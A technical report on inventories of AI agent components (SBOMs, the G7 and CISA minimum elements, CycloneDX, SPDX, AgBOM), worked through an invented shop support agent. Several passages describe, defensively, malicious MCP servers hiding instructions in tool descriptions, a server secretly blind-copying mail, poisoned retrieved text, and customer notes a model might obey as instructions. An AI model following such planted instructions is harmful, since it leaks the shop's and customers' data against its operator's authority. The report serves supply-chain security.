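# Inventories of what AI agents are built from: models, prompts, tools and plugins

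## Software bills of materials and the parts of an agent

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. Programmers write only part of most applications. The rest comes from packages that other people publish, many of which depend on further packages, so an owner without a list has little idea what is running. The problem is larger for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through tools such as an email account or a database. Much of what shapes an agent's behaviour is text, a model on somebody else's computers, or a remote service, and other people can change any of these without touching the agent's code. Governments, companies and researchers are therefore extending the SBOM to cover these components.

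Organisations use an SBOM when someone reports a dangerous flaw in a library and they need to know whether they run it, and where. The usual example is Log4Shell, a flaw that came to light in December 2021 in a Java logging library embedded in a great many products. An organisation with an SBOM for each system can search those lists instead of going through machines and writing to suppliers. Confirming that a library is absent is as useful as finding it, but harder. To "prove the negative", as the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) puts it, an organisation needs a complete or nearly complete list.

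### What one entry holds

The department asked for seven data fields. Five describe the component: its supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependency relationships. The other two record who compiled the list and when. The department only recommended including a hash. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad made the hash a standard field and renamed the supplier the "producer" in the replacement, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Here is an entry for an invented package, tillflow.

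| Field | What it records | Entry for tillflow |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who made the component | Tillflow Ltd |
| Name | The name its maker gave it | tillflow |
| Version | Which release this is | 2.3.1 |
| Identifier | A key for looking it up in other databases | pkg:pypi/tillflow@2.3.1 |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the file | 9c41…e07b |
| Dependencies | What it needs in order to run | A web-request library, a template library |

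The identifier is useful even alongside the name and version because names are unreliable. Companies merge, and open-source projects split into copies that are developed separately. A standard identifier lets a program match the entry to a vulnerability database without a person guessing whether two similar names mean the same thing.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. If someone alters one character of tillflow 2.3.1 and republishes it under the same version number, the hash will no longer match. *Pinning* means fixing a component to one exact version or hash so that it cannot change unnoticed. A shop that pins tillflow 2.3.1 by its hash gets that file or an error, while a shop that asks for "the latest tillflow" gets whatever the maker published most recently. *Provenance* is where a component came from, who made it and how it reached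 the system. For example, this copy of tillflow came from a public registry, where Tillflow Ltd uploaded it from its own account. A *transitive dependency* is a component that is included because another component needs it. If the shop's programmers choose tillflow and tillflow needs a template library, the shop also runs that library, even though nobody there chose it.

Lists tend to leave out transitive dependencies. In 2021 the Department of Commerce required lists to include only top-level dependencies, with enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. It also told whoever compiles a list to distinguish components that have no further dependencies from those whose dependencies are unknown, and told readers to assume a list is incomplete unless its compiler states otherwise. Hashes can also be missing, because a tool that reconstructs a list by examining finished software may not have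 access to the original file needed to compute the hash.

### From packages to models

The Commerce Department published the seven fields on 12 July 2021. Two months earlier, Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, had given the department 60 days to do so. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had been working on the idea with industry since 2018. The department called the result a starting point. For the time being, it asked cloud providers only to declare that they keep an SBOM internally and can act on it, because their customers neither run nor maintain the software. A company that builds an agent on a hosted model depends on this kind of service.

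AI entered the discussion in 2023, when Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on CISA's website, that AI is a type of software and that SBOMs should therefore include AI models and their dependencies, including data. Edwards (2023) reported the post on 21 August in *CISA's Christine Lai, Jonathan Spring*. The SBOM recommendation was one sentence in a general call for ordinary security practice, and it did not specify any fields.

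The argument extends easily to models and training data, but less well to an agent, whose behaviour also depends on things other than code, models and datasets. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide an agent program into six kinds of part: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools and skills), memory, and control policies, such as a rule that a human must approve an action. They observe that existing SBOMs mostly list packages, and that AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) add models and datasets.

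### One request through a support agent

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its customer-service page. Two of the agent's parts use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call outside tools; an MCP server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools in this way. The agent consists of:

- an orchestration package, tillflow, which assembles the model's input and carries out tool calls;
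- a hosted model, which a model company runs and the shop's program calls by name;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's staff wrote;
- an email MCP server, which an outside developer publishes as a package and the shop runs on its own machine;
- an order-database MCP server, which the vendor of the shop's order system runs remotely;
- a refund skill, a folder of written instructions with a small script that works out the amount;
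- an index of the returns policy, which tillflow can search.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before tillflow sends that message to the model, it has to assemble the rest of the input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this. Codex's request has fields for instructions and tool definitions, and a list of messages. The list starts with a description of what the agent may do on the machine, followed by any developer instructions, user instructions that Codex gathers from several sources, a note on the working folder and, last, what the user typed.

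Coding agents commonly take standing instructions from instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md stored with the project's other files. Anyone who can edit the project can edit them. The shop's agent has no project folder, so its standing instructions are all in the system prompt. Its tool definitions come from the two MCP servers, and each definition gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the input format.

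The next part is retrieved text. Tillflow searches the index for passages about damaged goods and pastes two paragraphs of the returns policy into the input. If a colleague rewrote the policy page yesterday and the index includes the new version, the agent will offer different terms today, even though no one has released any software.

The whole bundle then goes to the model. In Anthropic's guide to its models, *API usage primer for Claude*, the sample request contains a model name, a limit on the length of the reply and the messages. The shop never holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so it cannot compute a hash of them. Chu (2026) makes this point about commercial models generally in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

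The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, in this case to look up the order. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request; the application runs the operation and returns the result, and the model never receives the tool's code. The wording of a tool's description therefore helps steer the agent, and if the code changes but the description does not, the model gets no indication of the change. Anthropic runs the code for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so an agent that uses them relies on software that is not on its owner's machines.

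The order database returns a record showing one kettle delivered four days ago and a free-text note from the customer. Tillflow adds this tool result to the input and sends everything to the model again. Chu observes that most agents add tool results without marking how far to trust them. The model could therefore treat a sentence in the customer's note as an instruction, even though the customer has much less authority over the agent than the shop does.

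On the next pass the agent reads the refund skill, runs its script and calls the email tool to send a confirmation. The cycle stops when the model produces a reply to the customer with no further tool calls.

Memory, the last part, takes several forms. Anthropic's interface keeps no state between requests, so the application has to send the full conversation every time. Within one conversation, then, the agent's memory is a transcript that tillflow holds. When a transcript grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which, Bolin explains, is encrypted and unreadable to the user. Beyond the transcript, Chu lists stores that last for a session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. If the shop's agent saves a note that this customer prefers store credit, the note will be in the input next month, even though nobody at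 the shop installed it.

### What a package list leaves out

A conventional SBOM of the shop's machine, however careful, would catch these parts unevenly.

| Part | What a package list shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration package | The package and its transitive dependencies | The shop's settings |
| Hosted model | The library that connects to it | Which model replies |
| System prompt | Nothing | The text and its edits |
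| Email MCP server | The installed package | Tool names, descriptions and input formats |
| Order-database MCP server | Nothing, since it runs elsewhere | Its operator, version and tools |
| Refund skill | Perhaps a library its script uses | The written instructions |
| Returns-policy index | The search software | The documents and their sources |
| Memory | The storage software | What the agent has stored |

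The email server is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it does appear on the list. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes in MCP servers, finds that a third-party server's tool names, descriptions and input formats directly affect the agent's planning, so it treats the server as more than an installed package. These details can also change after installation. Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation by sending a notification. A correct package entry would look the same before and after the change.

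Official rules allow these omissions. CISA's 2026 document defines the hash for executable files and lets whoever compiles the inventory exclude files that are not code, though it permits including security-relevant ones such as configuration files. That person could list a system prompt as configuration, but could also meet the minimum while omitting all the text the agent reads.

Some inventory generators miss an agent's prompts and tools. When Wang and colleagues ran several generators on 100 open-source agent projects, one from the company Trusera produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no prompts or tools. Automatic scanning can find these parts, since Drako's generator recovered 275 prompts and 194 tools and similar capabilities from the same projects.

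Even a list with all eight rows filled in would contain little about what the agent is allowed to do. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, give the example of an inventory that shows a browser library but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval. They scored inventory types on 16 capabilities. Ordinary SBOMs covered the equivalent of one, AIBOMs one and a half, and their own format 14. Much of that gap comes from the choice of capabilities. Many concern permissions, approvals and logging, which SBOMs were not designed to record, so the low score is better evidence of a different purpose than of poor design. The browser example holds regardless of the scoring. For the shop, it matters more whether the agent may issue refunds of any size unsupervised than which versions of most packages it uses.

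### Flawed components and malicious ones

A component reported as bad may contain a mistake, or somebody may have built it to do harm. An attacker might exploit an email server that carelessly passes a subject line to the operating system as a command, whereas a malicious email server already works for the attacker. Both kinds occur among MCP servers. Chu cites preliminary figures from Hou and colleagues, who analyzed hundreds of open-source servers and found that 43% had command-injection flaws like the one above and 5% had hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. Chu also reports that Liu and colleagues found 47 servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran remote code or quietly altered results. In the Postmark case, an email server added a hidden blind-copy address to outgoing mail.

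SBOMs are best suited to finding known vulnerabilities, which the Department of Commerce named as their main security use. The procedure is simple. An advisory lists the affected versions, and the owner searches for them and then upgrades. Many matches turn out not to matter. The department cited vendor data suggesting that only a small share of vulnerable components cause a security problem where they run, and it encouraged suppliers to publish machine-readable statements that a given product is "not affected".

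When a component is malicious, the search for it begins after the harm is done. If the shop's email server has been copying messages to a stranger, removing it today does not undo the disclosure. The shop needs to know when the bad version arrived, which systems ran it and which accounts it could reach, so it needs last month's inventory as well as today's. In 2021 the department considered this use for cloud providers, asking whether a provider could tell if a component had been part of a system at some earlier time.

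There is also no advisory to find until someone notices the attack, so until then a malicious package looks like any other entry. Hashes and provenance can give an earlier warning if an outsider has tampered with a file or published an imitation under a similar name. They don't help if the real maker, or someone who has stolen the maker's password, releases a malicious version through the usual channel, because the hash and the account will both be correct. Malicious text is even harder to catch, because a poisoned paragraph in the returns policy has no version number for an advisory to list, and the shop can find it only by comparing the page with an earlier copy.

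Pinning also has different effects in the two cases. If the shop pins its email server to version 1.4, a malicious 1.5 cannot be installed automatically, but a flaw in 1.4 will remain until someone at the shop moves to a later version.

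## Which fields and file formats have been proposed

To inventory an agent, people have to decide which facts to record about each component and which file format to use so that other people's programs can read the inventory. Government agencies have mostly worked on which facts to record, while open-source communities have mostly worked on file formats. Nearly all of them started with packages, models and datasets, so most of their proposals have no obvious place for the shop's system prompt or refund skill.

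### The G7's 50 elements

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on a list of fields for AI systems in May 2026. *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* fills in an outline that their G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in June 2025. It adds new fields to those in an ordinary SBOM. The group calls these new fields elements and sorts them into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it asks for |
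|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the inventory, when, with which tool and in which format, plus a digital signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version, components and purpose, and how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods, licence, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, collection and cleaning, sensitivity, licence, hash |
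| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to an inventory of the hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact file, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Most elements come with examples, which the group describes as illustrative, and most of an agent's parts appear in those examples. "Tools used by the AI system" is the last of six examples of infrastructure software, after firmware, package managers, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments. "Other software tools and components" is an example under the system's components. One supplier could therefore list the shop's email MCP server under infrastructure and another could list it under system components. The group does not ask, under either element, for the tool names, descriptions and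 input formats that the model reads.

The order-database server, which runs on its vendor's machines, fits better. The data flow element covers the interfaces of external services, traffic to and from the web, and the protocols agents use to communicate with one another. A full answer would show that the shop's agent exchanges customer records with an outside company, but not which version of the server that company runs.

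The returns-policy index is harder to place. Databases are an example of a system component, so the shop can list the index by name. But the fields for details about data, such as its source and hash, are in the dataset cluster. The group wrote that cluster for datasets used during a model's life, giving training and evaluation as examples. The shop never trained anything on its returns policy, so it could reasonably skip those fields.

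System prompts have no element. The closest match is an example under security controls, "prompt injection controls", meaning defences against text written to take over a model. An entry there would cover the shop's defences against other people's text but not the standing instructions its staff wrote. Skills have no element either, and the agent's stored memories would count at most as another database.

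In discussing agents, the group considered an element for how much a system decides by itself, and recognised that this would help in judging the damage a compromised system could do. It chose not to make autonomy a separate element, noting that countries may deal with it differently, for instance through safety requirements. The shop's inventory could therefore look the same whether its agent issues refunds by itself or needs a manager's approval.

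### CISA's general minimum

Two months later CISA and its partners issued their new minimum set of data fields for inventories of all software, including AI. It has 17 fields, up from seven in 2021. Eight describe each component and nine describe the inventory itself. Of the ten new fields, only the hash, the algorithm that produced it and the licence concern components. The other seven help a reader decide how far to rely on the inventory: the signature of whoever compiled it, its version, the name and version of the file format, the name and version of the tool, and the "generation context", which shows whether the inventory was compiled from source code or from finished software.

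The agencies also split what the 2021 document called "known unknowns" in two, so a compiler who leaves a field empty should now state whether the fact is unknown or withheld. The shop should enter "unknown" for the hash of its hosted model's weights, because it doesn't know the hash. The model company does know it, so it should enter "withheld" if it leaves the hash out of its own inventory. The shop can then tell whether there is anyone to ask. CISA wants compilers to have a process for answering questions about redacted security information, and it lets customers treat an inventory as incomplete when its compiler withholds essential data.

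The document adds no fields for AI. It mentions model cards and data cards, in which a maker describes a model or dataset, as possibly useful sources of information, and it refers readers to the G7 list, which CISA helped to write. All 17 of CISA's fields have a counterpart among the G7's 50, often in nearly the same words. Ten of these counterparts are in the G7's metadata cluster and seven are in its models cluster, where they describe a model instead of a software package. At most two-thirds of the G7 list is therefore new, and a supplier that already produces good SBOMs has a head start on the other fields.

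For agents, the rule on coverage matters more than any of the new fields. CISA now expects an inventory to include every component, with transitive dependencies, but still lets whoever compiles it leave out files that are not code. This exemption suits ordinary software, which can contain thousands of icons, translations and help pages that would make the useful entries hard to find, but some of an agent's non-code files contain instructions.

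The refund skill's script is code, so it belongs in the inventory. Its written instructions, which tell the agent when a refund is due, are optional. A system prompt is also optional if the shop keeps it in a text file. If a programmer typed the prompt into the program itself, it is part of a code file and any edit to it changes that file's hash, but the inventory doesn't show that the file contains a prompt.

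If a complete inventory does not list a flawed library, the reader can rule that library out. But if researchers report a refund skill with hidden instructions, and the inventory leaves out files that are not code, the skill could be in use without being listed. Somebody then has to search the machines for it.

Timing causes a similar difficulty. The agencies ask for a new inventory with each version or update of the software. But the shop's staff can rewrite the system prompt without releasing any software, and the rule doesn't clearly require a new inventory when they do.

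Someone who compiles the inventory carefully can avoid most of these problems by listing the agent's instructions as security-relevant files, but customers will have to ask for this and for hashes of the text files.

### A shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that the G7 list cannot serve as the minimum set of facts that every supplier provides. They wrote the memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman had earlier led work on SBOMs at the Commerce Department and CISA. They count 48 fields in the G7 list, although its clusters add up to 50.

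They object that the G7 agencies call the elements "not mandatory", whereas the Commerce Department set out in 2021 to establish a baseline. They also say that some elements, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently, and that the agencies drew up the list without broad participation from the people who would have to use it. Without an agreed minimum, they expect some companies to put off the work and others to spend money collecting data of little use.

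The agencies had a more modest aim. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI describes the list as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such an inventory, and expects it to change as AI develops. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls its work a first step and says implementation details are outside its scope. It also warns that an inventory does little for security until someone connects it to security advisories and to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

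The G7 list's vagueness is a bigger problem than its being voluntary. CISA's general minimum creates no legal requirements either, but it can still serve as a baseline because its fields are narrow. Under the G7 list's "security controls", one supplier could write "encryption and access controls" while another links to a long guideline. Both would have filled in the field, but a customer's software could not compare the answers. It could compare a model's name, version and hash, so a customer could build a usable minimum from part of the G7 list, but the document does not mark which part.

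Friedman and Leiserson's proposed starting point requires a full SBOM of the system, including the software that runs the agent and connects it to tools, and adds fields for datasets and models.

| | Suitable for a first version | Useful but harder to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name; version or date; location; integrity reference, such as a hash; sensitivity; licence; supplier; creator; supporting documentation | Original sources; datasets it derives from; country of origin; processing history |
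| Model | Name; version; identifiers; integrity reference; licence; supplier; original maker; models it derives from; supporting documentation | Role in the system |

The list separates the supplier of a model from its original maker. If the shop buys access to its model through a cloud company, the cloud company is the supplier and the model company is the maker. The shop needs both names because either company could change something. The G7 list has only a producer field, but the field can hold several names, and the list suggests including companies that fine-tuned the model.

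Many large model companies treat their training data as a trade secret, so the provenance fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep those fields anyway and have suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". They hope that visible gaps and pressure from customers will gradually lead companies to disclose more. It is uncertain whether this will happen, but a recorded gap is still more useful to a buyer than a missing field.

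Their dataset fields suit the returns-policy index better than the G7's because they cover data used for retrieval as well as training. The shop could record the index's date, its private location, the department that wrote the policy and a reference for checking its integrity. The memo says a hash is awkward for a large or shared collection of documents and allows another identifier that reveals tampering. It has no fields for system prompts, tool descriptions, skills or memory, although its broader suggested contract wording names tools and retrieval resources.

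The memo covers only what a system is built from, because no inventory can capture an agent's state at a given moment. Agents fetch outside data and call tools as they run, and some exist only for one task, acting on delegated authority. The memo also describes methods for governing run-time behaviour as too immature to require of everyone.

That is a good reason not to demand a record of everything an agent does, but a weaker reason to leave out prompts and skills, which are ordinary text. The shop's system prompt changes only when edited, and the shop can date and hash it more easily than it can identify a hosted model. A tool description from a remote server is less stable, but the shop can save a copy each time its agent loads one.

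### CycloneDX and SPDX

A file format fixes the names and structure of an inventory's fields, so one company's software can read another's list. CISA names CycloneDX and SPDX as widely used formats, and tells organisations to accept any widely used format that works with others. A supplier can use either one to deliver the fields described above, as long as the format has a place for them.

CycloneDX began in 2017 within OWASP, a volunteer organisation that works on software security. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, was the first to support AI, according to OWASP CycloneDX. Version 1.7 followed in October 2025, and Ecma International, a standards body, adopted it that December as the *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025).

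In version 1.7 every component must have one of 13 types. These include application, library, file, data and machine-learning model, but not agent, prompt, tool or skill. A model's entry can contain a model card with its intended uses, limitations, training parameters and datasets. The format lists outside interfaces that the software calls separately, as services. A service entry can include an address, the login requirements and the kinds of data that flow each way.

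The shop could fit its whole agent into this scheme with some improvisation. It would list Tillflow as a library, the hosted model as a machine-learning model, and the order-database server as a service. The system prompt could go in as a file with a hash, the refund skill as a group of files, and the returns-policy index as data. But another program could not tell from the format that one of those files contains the agent's standing instructions and another contains only reference text.

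CycloneDX allows custom properties for facts that have no field of their own. These are pairs of names and values that anyone can invent. Firmis' *CycloneDX BOM Reference*, a vendor's documentation, describes a property that marks a component as a skill, server, plugin, extension or agent. Software that does not recognise the property ignores it. If another vendor chose a different name for the same property, a customer with inventories from both could not find all its skills with a single search. CycloneDX keeps a public register of property names that could reduce this problem, but registration is optional.

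A valid CycloneDX file can also contain very little, because Ecma International requires only a type and a name for each component and makes the version, hash and supplier optional. A customer who asks for "an SBOM in CycloneDX" without listing the fields it wants could receive just a list of names. The format does let whoever compiles the file mark a section as complete, incomplete or unknown, which helps a reader who wants to prove that something is absent. Since version 1.7, the compiler can also record who supplied a particular fact. The shop could use this to show that its model's version number came from the model company and that nobody at the shop checked it.

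Version 2.0 of OWASP CycloneDX would add sections specifically for agents, according to a preview. A section for declared behaviour would cover what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human has to approve. Another, for observed behaviour, would cover what the finished system does. For example, a shop could declare that its agent may issue refunds up to £50 without approval, and an assessor could compare that limit with the refunds recorded.

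This covers an area that Friedman and Leiserson considered too immature for a universal requirement, but the two positions are compatible because a format can offer a field without requiring anyone to fill it. The agent may produce its own record of observed behaviour. OWASP CycloneDX expects a test suite or an independent assessor to be able to check that record. Someone should check it, because a compromised agent could leave out the actions that matter most. The preview mentions tools and approvals only briefly and doesn't mention system prompts or skills.

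OWASP CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in the autumn of 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. No announcement of either had appeared by early December, so 1.7 is still the version to use. Existing files should keep working after the change to 2.0, according to the preview.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, groups its fields into profiles for particular purposes. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group added two profiles, AI and Dataset, to SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024. The AI profile documents models. The Dataset profile covers the data's origin, collection method, size, structure and intended use, as well as risks such as bias or sensitive personal data. Anyone compiling an inventory can use the two profiles alone or combine them with the rest of SPDX to describe a whole system.

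Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues have written a guide to putting the profiles into practice, and others are building tools. *AIGen* (2026) presents a program that extracts what it can from a machine-learning pipeline's records and uses a language model to help produce an SPDX inventory. Its developers had not yet applied it to real pipelines.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the fields of its own security framework with those of SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. The framework includes fields for evidence such as the rules a program follows when it loads a model file and the results of probing the model while it runs. Neither format had an explicit field for this evidence. The framework's fields overlapped more with SPDX than with CycloneDX, but a comparison based on one framework is a poor basis for ranking the formats overall, and CycloneDX has since released a newer version.

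### AgBOM

Outside research proposals such as AgentRiskBOM, the main attempt to design an inventory around the agent is the Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), part of an OWASP project on making agents observable. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* defines six kinds of entry and presents them as an extension of existing formats.

| Entry | What AgBOM records | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard packages | Name, description, version | Tillflow and its dependencies |
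| Models | Name, version, description, address, context window (how much text it can take in), settings | The hosted model |
| Capabilities | Other agents it has found, and MCP servers with their name, version, protocol version and capabilities | The email and order-database servers |
| Knowledge | Name, description, structure, search method | The returns-policy index |
| Memory | Name, description, type, size, location, search settings | Saved notes about customers |
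| Tools | Name, description, input scheme, address | "Send email", "look up order" |

CISA's minimum barely covers four of the six. CISA calls for a new inventory with each new version of the software, while OWASP calls for updating the AgBOM whenever an agent, MCP server, tool, knowledge source, memory or model is added, is removed or changes its capabilities. OWASP's approach suits MCP servers, whose tool lists can change during a conversation.

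The phrase "changed capabilities" is ambiguous, however. Suppose the developer of the email server keeps the tool's name but adds a sentence to its description instructing the model to copy every message to another address. The tool has no new capabilities, but the agent may behave very differently. Because AgBOM records descriptions, the shop could spot the change by comparing two inventories, but only if something had prompted it to make the second one. Comparing inventories wouldn't reveal an edit to the text in a knowledge source. If someone rewrites a page of the returns policy, the index keeps its name, structure and search method, so its entry stays the same.

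AgBOM is designed for agents but has no entry for system prompts or skills. Its stated purposes include finding out who wrote each component, but the entries for packages, models, tools, knowledge and memory have no field for an author or producer. They also have no field for a hash. Packages, models and MCP servers have a version field, but tools, knowledge sources and memory do not. From an AgBOM with just these fields, the shop could learn what its agent can reach, but much less about whether any of it is genuine.

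The project is also unfinished. OWASP lists the CycloneDX edition as a working draft, and the pages for the SPDX and SWID editions contain only a request for help. CISA dropped SWID, a third format, from its own list because it is not widely used.

The sample file in OWASP's draft *AgBOM with CycloneDX* describes an invented agent that summarises financial information with two tools, a web search and a program that runs Python code. The agent has the type "service" and the tools have the type "tool", neither of which is among the 13 component types in CycloneDX version 1.7, so software that checks files strictly against that standard would reject the sample. The sample also records the language model as a custom property of the agent, although CycloneDX has a proper type for models, so a company searching its inventories for that model could miss this one. A few other custom properties record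 useful facts, including that the search tool is read-only and that the Python tool runs in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine. The sample omits the system prompt. Developers can borrow ideas from the draft, but a customer could not yet require suppliers to follow it.

### Which documents cover which parts

The table shows how these documents apply to the shop's agent. "Optional" means that a compiler may include the part, but the minimum does not require it. The table omits SPDX 3.0, which has AI and Dataset profiles for models and datasets, alongside its ordinary entries for software.

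| Part | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | CISA | Friedman and Leiserson | Ecma International (CycloneDX 1.7) | OWASP (AgBOM draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration package | Infrastructure software | Required | Required, in the SBOM | Library | Package |
| Hosted model | Models cluster | General fields only | Model fields | Machine-learning model | Model |
| System prompt | No element | Optional | No field | File, with no sign that it is a prompt | No entry |
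| Email MCP server | Example only | Package only | Package only | Application | Capabilities and tools |
| Order-database MCP server | Data flow | Further guidance needed for cloud services | Connecting software only | Service | Capabilities and tools |
| Refund skill | No element | Script required, instructions optional | Script only | Files, or a custom property | No entry |
| Returns-policy index | "Databases" as an example | Search software; documents optional | Dataset fields | Data | Knowledge |
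| Memory | "Databases" as an example | Storage software only | No field | Data | Memory |
| Refund limits and approvals | Access controls as an example | No field | No field | Custom property; fields planned for 2.0 | No entry |

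## Recording the model

Most of the proposed formats ask for a model's name, version, producer and hash. How well those fields identify the model depends on who holds the weights. An organization that downloads a model and runs it on its own machine can examine every file, but one that pays another company to run the model has only a name and that company's promises about which model the name refers to.

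### Downloaded weights

Suppose the shop downloads heron-8b, an invented open model, to save money. It gets the model from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. The model sits in a repository, an online folder with a recorded history. Every time the maker saves a change, the site creates a *commit*, a snapshot of the whole folder with its own identifier. Programs often request a repository by name alone and receive the newest commit. If the maker replaces the weights in March, shops that downloaded heron-8b in February and April are running different models with the same name. Their inventories will show the difference only if they include the commit.

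One folder can also hold several copies of the same model, so the shop needs a hash of each file it loads. The copies usually differ in *quantization*, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at four bits. But four bits can express only 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, weights of 0.31 and 0.36 both become 0.33. Real methods use better-chosen values but still lose information. Two people who quantize the same model in different ways will get different files, and the resulting models will sometimes give different answers.

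Some important files contain no weights. A *tokenizer* splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, and the model receives only these numbers. With the wrong tokenizer, the model in effect receives a different text. A template, often stored with the tokenizer, marks which words come from the system prompt and which from the user. Someone could change how the agent behaves by editing either file, and the hash of the weights would stay the same.

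An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a program applies on top of a model, for example to teach the model the shop's tone. Its entry in the inventory needs its own hash and the exact version of the model it was made for.

| Field | Entry for heron-8b | What the shop could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and commit | heron-labs/heron-8b, commit 4e1b…77a0 | The maker has changed the model since |
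| Weight files | Three files, each with a hash | Someone has swapped or altered a file |
| File format and quantization | Format, number of bits, method, who did it | The copy answers differently from the original |
| Tokenizer and template | A hash for each | The model receives different input |
| Adapter | Name, hash, model it was made for | The shop's agent behaves unlike the plain model |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from heron-base, with its commit | A flaw in the older model affects this one |

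A matching hash is stronger evidence than a mismatch. Converting the weights to another file format changes every hash, even if all the numbers stay the same and the model is therefore unchanged. To find out whether a mismatch matters, the shop would have to compare the numbers themselves or rerun its tests.

*Lineage*, the chain of models from which this one derives, is the hardest row to fill in. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) reports that some model cards on Hugging Face refer to the original weights or the training data, but these links are optional and have no standard form. A program therefore cannot reliably trace a model's ancestors, and a person reading the card has to trust whoever uploaded it.

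Knowing a model's ancestor isn't enough to tell whether the model is safe. Chu cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. So even if heron-base passed a safety test, the shop still has to test heron-8b.

### Hosted models and their names

The company that runs a hosted model decides which model each name refers to. Some names always refer to one *snapshot*, a version whose weights stay the same. Others are *aliases*, which the company can switch to a newer snapshot.

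OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind the alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. An inventory with chat-latest in its model field would have been correct throughout, but it would not have shown which snapshot handled a refund in July and which handled one in September.

You can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic used to put a date in the name of each snapshot, and the same name without the date was an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that since the 4.6 generation, names have no dates but each still refers to a single fixed snapshot. So claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. Anthropic says customers often get this wrong.

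Even a model name that includes a date can later refer to a different model. In May 2025 Google redirected gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a version released on 6 May, and in June it redirected the same name to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version", but the only snapshot it lists, gpt-6-astra, has no date. Customers cannot tell from this page whether OpenAI would give an improved Astra a new name.

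Some aliases depend on the user's account. According to Anthropic, the setting "best" in its coding agent, Claude Code, selects a Fable model for accounts that have access to one and an Opus model for the rest. Two programmers with the same settings file could therefore use different models. For an agent with such a setting, the inventory needs to record both the name in the file and the model that was used.

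Past changes can be hard to reconstruct. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the snapshot of 6 August 2024. A reply listed the current snapshot for each alias but gave no start dates. If the provider returns a model name in its responses, the shop can avoid this problem by saving that name with each request.

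### What happens when a model retires

Hosted models do not last long, and the three leading American providers treat the end differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to stay fixed | All names since the 4.6 generation; dated names before that | Snapshots, some with dates | "Stable" names |
| Names that move | Short names of models before 4.6 | chat-latest | Names ending in "latest" |
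| Minimum notice of retirement | 60 days for publicly released models | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | Two weeks for previews |
| A request after retirement | Fails | Fails | Often goes to a newer model |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, two months after the announcement. A program that still requests it gets an error. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December, and fine-tuned versions shut down when their base model does. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form programs can read, so the shop's inventory software could look up the date for its model every night.

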